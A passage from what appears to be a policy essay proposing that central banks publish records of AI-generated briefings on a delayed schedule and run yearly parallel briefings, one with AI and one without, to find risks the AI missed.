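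When to release the AI records is easier to settle. The Federal Reserve releases full transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years, and the Bank of England after eight. Central banks could publish the AI records on the same schedule and show them to a parliamentary committee in confidence before then. The records matter more if central banks explain their decisions less in the meantime. At Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June, the Federal Reserve issued a much shorter statement with little guidance about future policy, and Warsh submitted no personal rate projection, according to Darden Report's *What Did Kevin Warsh's Fed Debut Reveal* (2026). The Report consulted the creator of an AI tool trained on decades of Federal Reserve transcripts and speeches to help interpret the meeting.

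A record of what AI produced doesn't show what the AI left out. To find omissions, a central bank could once a year have two teams prepare separate briefings for the same meeting from the same data, one with AI and one without. Committee members would receive both. If the team without AI raised a serious risk that the other briefing had missed, the central bank would know which part of its analysis to return to people and would have an example to show parliament.
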